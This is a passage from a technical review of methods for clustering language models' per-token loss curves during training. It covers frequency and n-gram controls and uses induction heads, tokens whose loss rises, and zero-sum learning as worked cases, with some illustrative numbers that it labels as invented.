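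The classifier's accuracy should be compared with random guessing and with the cluster's reproducibility across training runs. Suppose a cluster contains 2 percent of all tokens, and 45 percent of the tokens that the classifier assigns to it really belong there. Guessing would get 2 percent, so the text features are clearly informative. How much they leave unexplained depends on how well the cluster reproduces. If only 50 percent of its members end up together again in a second run, the features predict membership nearly as well as repeating the training does, leaving little for a mechanism to explain. If 90 percent end up together, about half of a very stable cluster remains unexplained.

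A cluster can also mislead when one word dominates it. If 80 percent of its members are prepositions but 60 percent are the word "of", the cluster may have nothing to do with prepositions as a class. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a control that would catch this. They train simple classifiers to read properties such as part of speech from a model's internal state. They then train a second classifier on labels assigned to each word at random. It can succeed only by memorising words, so they subtract its score from the first classifier's.

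A researcher can adapt this to clusters by giving each vocabulary item a random label, matching the real labels' overall frequencies, and measuring the cluster's homogeneity again. In the example, whichever label "of" gets will cover at least 60 percent of the cluster, so the 80 percent figure for prepositions is much less impressive.

### Clustering what the features leave over

The regressions of Michaelov and colleagues also suggest a way to remove the effect of text features before clustering. Fitting one at every checkpoint gives each token a predicted loss curve:

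$$\hat\ell_i(t) = a(t) + b(t)\,f_i + c(t)\,g_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the logarithm of the token's frequency, $g_i$ is the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fitted weights at checkpoint $t$. Each additional feature adds another term. Two tokens with the same features have the same predicted curve. Subtracting a token's predicted curve from its actual curve gives its *residual curve*, and clustering the residual curves groups tokens whose actual curves differ from their predicted curves in similar ways.

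Adjusting for frequency can change a result substantially, as the earlier study by Chang and Bergen shows. The correlation between the age at which the models acquired a word and the lowest loss they reached on it was 0.88 to 0.92, so the two measurements looked almost interchangeable. When Chang and Bergen adjusted both for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

Residual curves need careful reading. In this invented example, both tokens are rare and have the same features, so their predicted curve is the same:

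| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 15 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Repeated name: loss | 15 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Repeated name: residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| New name: loss | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| New name: residual | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +4 |

The residual for the repeated name has a sharp drop that its features can't explain. The residual for the new name rises because similar tokens improved while its own loss has stayed flat since checkpoint 2. Anyone who saw only the residuals might mistake this rise for forgetting, so the plot of each residual cluster should include the original loss curves.

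A straight-line regression can also fail to remove part of the frequency effect. If the loss on very common tokens falls faster than the line predicts, their residuals will dip together and form a cluster. Plotting the average residual against frequency at several checkpoints will show this, and fitting a curve instead of a line usually fixes it. Most tokens will have nearly flat residuals, which have to be removed before clustering by correlation, just like flat loss curves.

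### Comparing clusters with matched tokens

Matching avoids assuming a particular formula for a feature's effect. For each member of a cluster, the researcher finds several tokens outside it with nearly the same frequency and 5-gram probability, for example within 0.3 bits on both, which is a difference of up to about 23 percent in each probability. The researcher should count and report members without a good match, because they are often the rarest and most interesting tokens.

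Two tokens can have the same 5-gram probability for different reasons. If a sequence of five tokens never occurs in the training data, the usual calculation *backs off* to the last four tokens, then the last three, and so on. One token can therefore get its score by completing a familiar five-token phrase, and another by being fairly common on its own. Matching tokens on the length of the n-gram used, as well as on probability, separates these cases.

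It also helps to split predictability into the part due to frequency and the part due to context. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues include *pointwise mutual information* among the properties they study for this purpose. It is the second term in

$$\log P(w \mid c) = \log P(w) + \log\frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

where $w$ is the token and $c$ is the token or tokens just before it. If "States" has a frequency of 0.05 percent and follows "United" 70 percent of the time, the second term is 10.5 bits. If "the" has a frequency of 5 percent and follows "of" 25 percent of the time, it is only 2.3 bits. A model that has learned frequencies but no bigrams still has nearly everything to learn about "States", and much less about "the".

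The obvious next step would be to check whether the losses on the matched tokens fell at the same time as those in the cluster. But the algorithm put tokens in the cluster *because* their losses fell at that time, so the matched tokens will differ from them almost automatically. Two comparisons avoid this circularity:

- **A different run.** The researcher forms the cluster in one run and compares its members with the matched tokens in another. If the members' losses still fall together and the matched tokens' losses don't, chance fluctuations in the first run can't explain the difference.
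- **A property of the text that played no part in the clustering.** If 60 percent of the cluster's members complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the passage, and only 5 percent of the matched tokens do, repetition probably matters. If both figures are 60 percent, repetition doesn't distinguish the cluster.

The strictest match is the same vocabulary item in a different context, such as "haven" at the second mention of the councillor and "haven" in "a safe haven for birds". The two tokens then have the same frequency, the same spelling, the same vector in the model's output layer, and usually the same part of speech. Only the context can explain a difference in timing. This comparison works best for fairly common items, because rare ones may occur only once in the sample.

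### When the control removes the mechanism

A cluster that passes all these checks has a reproducible pattern that frequency and 5-gram probability can't explain. The cause could be a shared mechanism, but it could also be the amount of context the tokens need, or the subject or format of the passages. Michaelov and colleagues found that similarity in meaning to the context still helps to predict a model's probabilities after accounting for n-grams, so this similarity is worth adding to the features. Passing the checks justifies the extra work of ablating parts of the model.

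A failed check is harder to interpret than a passed one. If frequency alone explains a cluster, there is no reason to suspect a shared mechanism. But if n-gram probability explains it, the shared mechanism may be n-gram prediction. In that case, removing the effect of n-gram probability also removes the tokens that the mechanism helps predict.

The evidence for such a mechanism is strong. Chang and Bergen found a bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B, containing 0.17 percent of the model's non-embedding parameters, that could alone produce losses that correlate at 0.959 with those of a bigram model. Ablating it did about as much damage as ablating a subnetwork chosen to preserve as much of the full model's behaviour as possible, while ablating a random subnetwork of the same size and layout did almost none. This comparison matters because the search also finds weaker bigram subnetworks in untrained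 models, so finding one doesn't prove that the model uses it.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) also links longer n-grams to changes inside the model. During the first 900 steps, the model it studies came within 0.3 nats of the best possible bigram predictions. Its predictions of common 3- and 4-grams improved over the next 5,600 steps. In that period, removing the model's information about token positions began to hurt its predictions, and some first-layer attention heads attended more to the previous token. A cluster of tokens that complete common three-word phrases could easily reflect this change, and controlling for 5-gram probability would remove the cluster.

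A more flexible n-gram control removes more of the model's behavior from the analysis. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) approximated models' predictions with sets of rules based on n-gram counts. The rules agreed with the model's top prediction 79 percent of the time on simple children's stories and 68 percent of the time on Wikipedia. A control built from such rules would remove most of the model's behavior, including the effects of whatever mechanisms produce it.

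Fortunately, n-gram probabilities from the training data don't capture induction heads, which rely on the passage itself. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences that each followed their own random rules, so the models had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of them. The heads did this by matching the preceding tokens to earlier parts of the sequence, giving exact matches more weight than partial ones. Within the article about the councillor, for instance, a single mention is enough to make the probability of "haven" after "Quill" equal to 1.

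The right control therefore depends on which mechanism the researcher suspects:

| Suspected mechanism | Control for | Leave in |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram prediction | frequency | bigram and longer n-gram probabilities |
| Stored longer phrases | frequency, bigram probability | 3-gram to 5-gram probabilities |
| Induction heads | frequency, 5-gram probability in the training data | n-gram probability within the passage |

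Someone with no particular mechanism in mind can apply the controls one at a time, starting with frequency, and note which one makes each cluster disappear. If a cluster remains after controlling for frequency but disappears after controlling for bigram probability, the natural next step is to ablate the bigram subnetwork. Loss should then rise more on the cluster's tokens than on equally common tokens that the preceding token doesn't predict.

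## Testing the method on tokens that improve when induction heads form

Induction heads are the best available test of whether tokens that improve together share a mechanism. Researchers know what these heads compute, so they can predict which tokens will improve when the heads form and which will get worse.

### The turn in the loss vectors

Olsson and colleagues recorded their models' losses on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, at every saved checkpoint. These losses form a table with a row for each token and a column for each checkpoint. Clustering compares the rows, whereas Olsson and colleagues compared the columns, each of which summarizes the model's predictions at one checkpoint. They used *principal component analysis* to find the directions along which the columns vary most. Plotting each checkpoint along the top two directions shows a training run as a path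 in two dimensions.

In models with more than one layer, the path bends abruptly as induction heads form. The bend occurred between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the full-scale models, and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. It means that the losses stopped falling in the same proportions as before, so a different set of tokens began to account for most of the movement. If every loss had started to fall faster in the same proportions, the checkpoints would have kept moving in the same direction with longer steps.

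In the same window, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and it barely changed afterwards. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no bend and little of this growth. They can still learn bigrams (which tokens commonly follow which), so the bend in deeper models is probably more than the usual step from learning token frequencies to learning bigrams.

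The growth of 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, also gives a rough estimate of the cluster's expected size. If each token that benefited improved by 5 bits, about 7 percent of the tokens near the 500th position would account for all of the growth. The share should be smaller in shorter passages because fewer names and phrases recur in them.

### One rule, opposite curves

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were in text that repeated earlier tokens. They then plotted the full loss curves of two tokens.

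The loss on "leys" in "The Dursleys" falls sharply during the window when induction heads form, because the name appears several times in the paragraph and the model can now complete it from an earlier mention. The same copying rule raises the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so the model now predicts "D", the first piece of that name.

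A small calculation shows why the two curves aren't mirror images. Suppose an induction head moves a share $s$ of the probability to the token it copies, taking it from all tokens in proportion. If a token had probability $p$ before, it now has

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s \ \text{ if the head copies it}, \qquad p' = (1-s)\,p \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $s$ = 0.6 and both tokens have an invented starting probability of 1 percent, the loss on "leys" falls from 6.6 bits to 0.7, while the loss on "Potter" rises only from 6.6 to 8.0. With these numbers, the head lowers the average loss if the pattern repeats more than about 18 percent of the time. Training therefore favours the rule even though the rule makes some predictions worse.

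Any clustering that accounts for the direction of change will put "leys" and "Potter" in different clusters, so one mechanism can produce two clusters. Using absolute correlation can put them in the same cluster, but only if the usual filter for flat curves hasn't already removed "Potter". The loss on "Potter" rises by $-\log_2(1-s)$ bits whatever the token's starting probability, which gives 1 bit for $s$ = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for $s$ = 0.9. For many tokens like "Potter", the loss will therefore rise so little that the filter removes them.

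Tokens whose losses rise are worth keeping because frequency explains the increases poorly. More training on "Potter" should make the model better at predicting it, and the frequency of "Mrs Potter" in the training data doesn't suddenly change when the induction heads form. Losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to induction heads, as the loss on the comma after "Manchester United" did. But if losses rise mainly where earlier text in the passage suggests the wrong next token, and do so just as the losses on repeated names fall, a shared copying rule explains the changes much better than shared frequency.

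### Evidence that the heads cause the change

So far this is only a coincidence in timing, if a striking one. To test it, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a *key*, a vector that describes each earlier position. An induction head needs keys that describe the token *before* each position, and in a normal model an earlier layer has to supply that information. In the altered "smeared key" models, each head $h$ can mix it in directly:

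$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the key at position $j$, and the model learns the number $\alpha^h$, which sets the proportions of the mixture. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition too, and two-layer models went through it earlier than normal ones. The learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the small models' window, but this can't explain why the transition moved, because the altered and normal models had the same learning rate schedule.

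Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from their small models, one at a time, by setting each head's output to zero. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately, they consider the evidence only suggestive, because removing a head can disturb those layers in ways largely unrelated to the head's normal function. They didn't run ablations on the full-scale models.

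One of their ablation measurements is especially relevant to clustering. For each of the 10,000 tokens, they subtracted the loss at the start of the window from the loss at the end, then scaled the resulting vector to length 1 to get $b$. They then removed a head, recorded the change in loss on every token as a vector $a$, and calculated $a \cdot b$. This was negative for induction heads, so removing them partly reversed the changes in loss over the window.

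Suppose the only two tokens are "leys", which fell by 5.9 bits, and "Potter", which rose by 1.3. If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 5 bits and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 1, then

$$a \cdot b = \frac{5 \times (-5.9) + (-1) \times 1.3}{\sqrt{5.9^2 + 1.3^2}} \approx -5.1$$

Both tokens shift the result in the same direction, so "Potter" counts as evidence for the mechanism under this measurement, but clustering by loss-curve shape would separate it from "leys".

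However, removing any useful head can make the product negative just by making predictions worse in general, because most losses fall during any early stretch of training. In a six-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that wasn't an induction head and developed only in the second half of training, yet removing it also looked like reversing the transition. They couldn't explain this result. Subtracting the average change from $a$ and from $b$ before multiplying them would reduce the problem.

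The main ablations also preserved each removed head's influence on where later heads attend. This isolates each head's direct effect on the prediction, but it misses most of the contribution of the earlier head that determines where an induction head attends. To disable the whole mechanism, an ablation would need to let the attention patterns change as well.

Olsson and colleagues raise a more serious alternative. In the window, the model may acquire a general ability to combine attention heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as other mechanisms that need this ability. The smeared-key experiment shows that one-layer models can go through the transition without combining layers, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms forming in an ordinary deep model. Olsson and colleagues consider this alternative more likely in larger models, which have more heads to spare.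 If they are right, a cluster of tokens that improved in the window could depend on several mechanisms that all need this ability.

### Stages in a small model

An induction circuit has at least two parts, which form at different times. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked both parts in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters, the same model whose early n-gram learning the previous section described. They divided training into stages using the *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, which is lower when the weights can vary more freely without raising the loss. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A stage ends where the estimate of $\lambda$ levels off.

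| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | predictions approach bigram probabilities |
| 900–6,500 | the model learns common 3- and 4-grams; the heads of the future circuit start to share information |
| 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads; in-context learning improves |

When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Harry Potter paragraph, they found that predictions of the pieces of "Dursley" after its first appearance in the text improved between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The heads had started to work together before step 6,500, when neither the outputs nor the attention patterns had changed measurably. A sharp drop in a token's loss therefore marks roughly when a mechanism starts to work, which may be thousands of steps after its parts began to form.

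Different clusters may not have separate mechanisms. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that heads attending to the previous token may help with common n-grams too. If so, a cluster of common phrases and a later cluster of repeated names could both depend on these heads, even though their losses fell at different times.

All five of their training runs went through these four stages, and the runs differed more later. The exact boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. The last stage in the table covers 8,500 steps, so a token whose loss fell during it could easily have improved for some other reason.

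### When the heads form in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in public checkpoints of three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, on synthetic text with a repeated pair, it attended at least 50 times as much to the correct position as to a typical other position. Xu compared the heads that passed this test earliest with those that passed it at the end of training by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one.

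| Model | Three heads pass by | Overlap of early and final heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens (earliest public checkpoint) | 0.29 |

These dates are approximate. Xu's main analysis of Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. But a separate calibration in the same paper includes step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where the most selective head already scores 125, well above the threshold of 50. At least one strong induction head had therefore probably formed by then, which agrees with the estimate by van der Wal and colleagues. Dating the heads in one's own checkpoints is safer than taking a window from another study.

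The low overlap can make ablation results misleading. Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their strongest early heads and gained others, while OLMo only gained heads. When Xu disabled the Pythia heads that later faded, accuracy on the synthetic text fell by 10.2 percentage points at the checkpoint where they had first passed, but disabling them at the end of training didn't lower accuracy at all. Someone who clusters early drops in loss and then ablates these heads in the finished model might wrongly conclude that the heads never mattered.

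A search for induction heads can also miss part of the mechanism. One OLMoE head never met the test for an induction head, but it consistently attended to earlier copies of the current token. Disabling it cut accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer. Xu studied only one run of each model, and accuracy at the end of training was only about 4 to 5 percent, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general point that such a search can miss relevant heads.

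### Changing the training data

If a cluster depends on induction heads, changing when the heads form should also change when the cluster's loss drops. Experiments published in 2026 show that researchers can change when the heads form by altering only the training data.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample strengthens a given head. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on a sample $z$ and let $f$ be a measure of how well the head does its job. Giving $z$ a little more weight shifts the head's parameters roughly in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The effect on $f$ is then proportional to

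$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

with all derivatives taken only over the head's own parameters. The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of the same few characters over and over.

They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Duplicating the high-scoring samples, at most 10 percent of the total, made induction heads form sooner. Blocking the model from learning from those samples delayed the heads. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. Each time, the timing of in-context learning shifted with that of the heads. The heads ended up about equally strong whichever samples they duplicated or blocked.

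This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could improve in-context learning in other ways while also strengthening induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Duplicating XML also makes XML tokens more frequent, which by itself should make their losses drop earlier. A stricter control would add the same tokens in an order that breaks up the repetitions.

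Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, report a similar result in a model with 3 million parameters. Giving more or less weight to selected tokens sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit. They chose the tokens by estimating how the model's components would respond to small changes in the data.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, came closer to separating the effect of the heads from that of frequency, because they changed when a model saw certain text without changing the total training data. They put 1.2 billion tokens of selected text at the start of training for a 1.485-billion-parameter model. The ability to use the previous token appeared early either way, but the ability to find matching earlier text developed sooner when the selected text came first. The model trained in this order matched the ordinary run's final validation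 performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Frequency over the whole run can't explain the difference, but frequency in the early text could.

The most useful experiment for clustering would take the tokens in a cluster from an ordinary run and track their losses in runs where induction heads form earlier or later. If the timing of their loss drops shifts by about as much as the timing of head formation, while the drops for equally common tokens outside the cluster don't shift, token frequency would be a weak explanation. The experiment avoids the side effects of ablation because it doesn't remove any part of the model.

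### A test for a real cluster

The most direct test combines the passages, the training statistics and the model's components. It requires a cluster of tokens whose losses fell while induction heads were forming and, if possible, another whose losses rose at the same time.

1. **Label the tokens.** A token *completes* a pair if the token before it appeared earlier in the passage with the same continuation. It *breaks* a pair if the token before it appeared earlier but never with this continuation. In the Harry Potter paragraph, "leys" completes a pair and "Potter" breaks one. The remaining tokens follow something new to the passage.
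2. **Find matched tokens outside the clusters.** Besides frequency and 5-gram probability, it is worth matching the frequency of the preceding token. "The" has nearly always appeared earlier, so most nouns after it break a pair, but an induction head has no strong expectation there.
3. **Compare the labels.** To avoid fitting noise, the clusters should come from one run and the losses in the next step from another.
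4. **Disable the induction heads as a group** at a checkpoint just after the drop, and disable equally many random heads in the same layers for comparison. Removing heads one at a time can hide their importance if another head does the same job.

Here are invented counts for steps 1 to 3, from a sample of 40,000 tokens:

| Group | Tokens | Complete a pair | Break a pair | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
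| Falling cluster | 2,000 | 1,240 (62%) | 60 (3%) | 700 (35%) |
| Matched with falling cluster | 2,000 | 360 (18%) | 500 (25%) | 1,140 (57%) |
| Rising cluster | 800 | 24 (3%) | 520 (65%) | 256 (32%) |
| Matched with rising cluster | 800 | 136 (17%) | 208 (26%) | 456 (57%) |

Tokens that complete a pair are 3.4 times as common in the falling cluster as among its matches, and tokens that break a pair are 2.5 times as common in the rising cluster. That would be strong evidence that repetition matters. Phrases that are common everywhere, such as "of the", can't explain the difference, because matching holds 5-gram probability fixed.

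The cluster needn't contain every token that completes a pair. If 7,600 tokens in the sample do so, the cluster includes only 16 percent of them. But some completions, such as the second word of "of the", already had a low loss, so an induction head could lower it only slightly. A fairer count uses only completions with a 5-gram probability below 1 percent. If 1,050 of 1,800 such completions are in the cluster, it includes 58 percent of them.

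The ablation might then give these average changes in loss, again invented and in bits:

| Tokens | Change while heads formed | Induction heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cluster, complete a pair | −5.0 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Falling cluster, all others | −4.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Rising cluster, break a pair | +1.4 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

The copying rule accounts for most of the drop in the first row. It also accounts for most of the rise in the last row, because the model predicts tokens like "Potter" better without the heads. But removing the heads barely affects the other 760 tokens in the falling cluster. Their losses fell at the same time and by almost as much, but that shared timing doesn't show that they improved through the same mechanism.

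After we subtract the effect of disabling random heads, disabling the induction heads raises the loss by 3.8 bits on each of the 1,240 completing tokens and by 0.1 bits on each of the rest, or 4,788 bits in total. The cluster improved by 9,696 bits, so the induction heads account for about 49 percent of that improvement. A plain homogeneity score of 62 percent would have made the cluster look more uniform than it is.

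The alternative proposed by Olsson and colleagues can be tested on the unexplained half of the tokens. If those tokens depend on other pairs of heads that learned to work together in the same window, disabling those pairs should raise the tokens' losses. If no such pair exists, the tokens probably improved for unrelated reasons.

If all the tokens in the falling cluster had responded strongly to the ablation, the labels would more likely be the problem, because induction heads do more than copy exact pairs. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule that finds exact repeats of one token. The rule recovered about 65 percent of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause, and matching two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent. In a model with 13 billion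 parameters, Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that matched words with their translations, and labels based on exact pairs would miss those tokens.

Olsson and colleagues came close to the full test in 2022. They had the loss curves, knew which heads to remove, and measured whether removing them reversed the changes in the window. But they added up the effects over all 10,000 tokens and did not cluster the tokens or match them on n-gram probability. Hoogland and colleagues, Xu, and Chen, Luo and Pan each carried out parts of the test on public or easily trained models, so a single small study could now combine these parts.

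## Interpreting tokens whose loss rises

The loss on "Potter" rose as a side effect of a useful copying rule that researchers already knew about, so the rise was easy to interpret. In an ordinary run, researchers have no such known rule to explain a cluster of tokens whose loss rises. The model may have lost an ability, but the rise can also come from an improvement, a trade-off between two groups of tokens, or a single bad checkpoint.

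### How common rises are

Xia and colleagues searched for rising tokens in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They took about 102,000 tokens from out-of-copyright books and fitted a straight line to each token's *perplexity*, the exponential of its loss. They counted a token as rising if the slope was positive and statistically significant.

When the lines started 10 percent of the way through training, every model had tokens whose loss rose. Xia and colleagues tracked the tokens that rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that in larger models their perplexity rose and then fell again. They had chosen these tokens using only the smaller model, so chance fluctuations in its run can't explain why the larger models also showed the rise. The smaller model seems to have stopped partway through a change that larger models complete, so a rise that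 looks permanent may be only the first part of that change.

Xia and colleagues couldn't work out what the rising tokens had in common. Neither part of speech nor position in the text set them apart. Their test also left about 40 percent of tokens unclassified as rising, falling or flat, and because it fits a straight line, it can miss a rise that fully reverses. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, which makes a slow random drift look more significant than it is.

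Forgettability, the sum of all the rises along a smoothed loss curve, includes rises that later reverse, such as those in most of the 269 tokens that Chang and colleagues singled out. These tokens were in the top 5 percent for forgettability and the bottom 5 percent for final loss. If the two measures were unrelated, about 2,500 tokens in a million would meet both criteria. The actual number is about a ninth of that because tokens with large rises tend to end with a high loss (the correlation is 0.62).

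### Learning and outgrowing token frequencies

Some rises come from the early n-gram phases. As the model learns how common each token is, the loss on a token that occurs once in 10 million rises from the chance level of 15.6 bits towards 23.3 bits. The loss on common tokens, such as the comma after "Manchester United", rises later, when the model starts to use context.

Chang and colleagues found 122 cases in which a token seemed to be learned early but was not. Most of these cases probably involve rare tokens. In 89 percent of them, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps, then rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of training. These rises aren't forgetting, because the model had learned almost nothing about the tokens.

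Tokens with similar frequencies and n-gram probabilities should share these rises. The residual curves from the frequency controls can test this, because they subtract the loss predicted from those two quantities. If a rise disappears from the residual curve, there is no reason to look for another cause.

### A new rule that gives the wrong answer

When a model learns a new rule, its loss rises on tokens that the rule predicts incorrectly. The rise should be fairly abrupt and coincide with falling losses on the tokens that the rule predicts correctly. The loss falls again if the model later learns when the rule doesn't apply.

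Chang and colleagues plot a highly forgettable token that may be an example. It appears in an advertisement for fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps. After the name has appeared once, the text continues "handles tedious tasks so fast", and the next token is "lane". The loss on "lane" has similar peaks and dips in all five runs. "So fast" often ends a clause, so a model that has just learned common phrases should assign a high probability to a comma or full stop. The loss should fall again once the model can copy the name from earlier in the passage. This explanation is a guess, because Chang and colleagues didn't examine the models' components.

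Xia and colleagues offer broader evidence that a rise in loss can reflect improvement. They subtracted the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter model and generated text from the difference. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The perplexity of this text fell throughout training in the 125-million-parameter model, but in a 1.3-billion-parameter model it fell and then rose. The method only guarantees a difference between the two models used to generate the text, so it doesn't explain the later rise in a third. As a model improves, it gives less probability to sentences that make little sense, so its loss on them should rise.

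This doesn't happen with all bad text. Xia and colleagues also tried replacing words with random ones and using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Larger models had lower perplexity on both.

A researcher can check for a wrong rule by comparing the model's full predictions just before and just after the loss rises. If one rule is responsible, most of the probability lost by the correct token should go to the answer the rule gives. Disabling the components that implement the rule should then lower the loss on the tokens whose loss rose.

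### Groups that pull in opposite directions

Losses can also rise without the model learning a new rule. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) describes *opposing signals*, which are pairs of groups of training examples that share a strong feature but need opposite predictions from it. In web text, for example, a colon is often followed by a line break, but also often by "the".

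Suppose these are the only two options, and the model gives the line break a probability of $q$ after any colon. Let $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so that raising $z$ makes a line break more likely. In nats, the losses on the two tokens change with $z$ at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{break}}}{\partial z} = -(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{the}}}{\partial z} = q$$

The gradients for the two groups always have opposite signs, so any change in $z$ that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other. If a share $f$ of colons come before a line break, the average gradient is $q - f$, which is zero when $q = f$. The average loss is then the lowest a model can reach by predicting from the colon alone, although the gradient for each example is still nonzero.

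With $f$ = 0.5, the best value of $q$ is 0.5, and both losses are 1 bit. If an update overshoots to $q$ = 0.8, the loss on line breaks falls to 0.32 bits and the loss on "the" rises to 2.32 bits. The next update moves $q$ back down, which raises the loss on line breaks and lowers the loss on "the". Both groups can improve together only when the model uses more of the context. For example, "there are three things to do:" usually introduces a list, while "to me it is obvious:" usually continues the sentence.

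To find such pairs, Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked the loss on every training example, picked out the examples whose loss had just risen or fallen the most, and grouped them by eye. When they trained GPT-2 on web text, they found the colon pair and another involving quotation marks, which some writers put before the full stop and others after it. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, where the loss rose on about half of the training examples at any given step. The swings in the most extreme groups sometimes grew until the overall loss spiked.

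Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that these swings reflect competing skills, and they found clusters that mirror each other along one direction in weight space. Rosenfeld and Risteski propose grouping examples automatically by the correlation between their loss histories. Finding opposing groups this way requires looking for strong negative correlations, which ordinary clustering treats as large distances.

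The swings may be hard to see in a language model's checkpoints. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained on random batches, the paired groups no longer alternated at every step and sometimes moved in the same direction. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, smoothed the swings in a small image classifier. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, any rapid swings that remain would look like noise, so the best place to look is a short stretch of closely spaced checkpoints. Opposing groups should reverse repeatedly, with little reason to expect the reversals at the same steps in another run, whereas a rise caused by a new rule should happen at about the same stage in every run.

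### Zero-sum learning

Conflicts between tokens may also explain why aggregate loss starts to fall more slowly. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and found that the decline in loss slowed abruptly after about 5,000 steps. According to their fitted curves, doubling the amount of training cut the smallest model's loss by about 11 percent before the slowdown and 1 percent after it. For the largest model, the figures were about 15 and 2 percent.

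They attribute the slowdown to *zero-sum learning*, in which the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose each other, so lowering the loss on some tokens raises it on others. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in token $i$'s loss between two checkpoints, they measure the *destructive interference* as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

If all losses move in the same direction, $D$ is 0. If the rises exactly cancel the falls, $D$ is 1. For four tokens with changes of −3, −1, +2 and +1, $D$ is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The aggregate loss changes by $M(1-D)$, where $M$ is the average absolute change per token.

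During the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. Most of the slowdown therefore came from changes cancelling out.

As long as the aggregate loss is falling, rises make up a share $D/2$ of all movement in the token losses. That share rose from 25 percent to 47.5 percent, so after the slowdown token losses moved up almost as much as down. A rising cluster at this stage therefore doesn't need a special event to explain it.

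However, random fluctuations also cancel out, so a high $D$ doesn't prove that tokens are trading off against each other. If each reading had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.43 nats around a slow decline, $D$ could also be 0.95 with an $M$ of about 0.5. So Mircea and colleagues also measured how much the gradients of different tokens cancel at each weight. This cancellation peaked at about the same time as the slowdown. They also considered whether updates were overshooting on some tokens because the loss had become more sharply curved, but the curvature fell during the slowdown.

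The gradient evidence is good but doesn't fully settle the cause. Individual gradients have to cancel wherever the average gradient is close to zero, as in the colon example at $q = f$, so strong opposition is partly another description of slow progress. Mircea and colleagues also acknowledge that their gradient analysis covers single steps, while their main loss measurements cover many.

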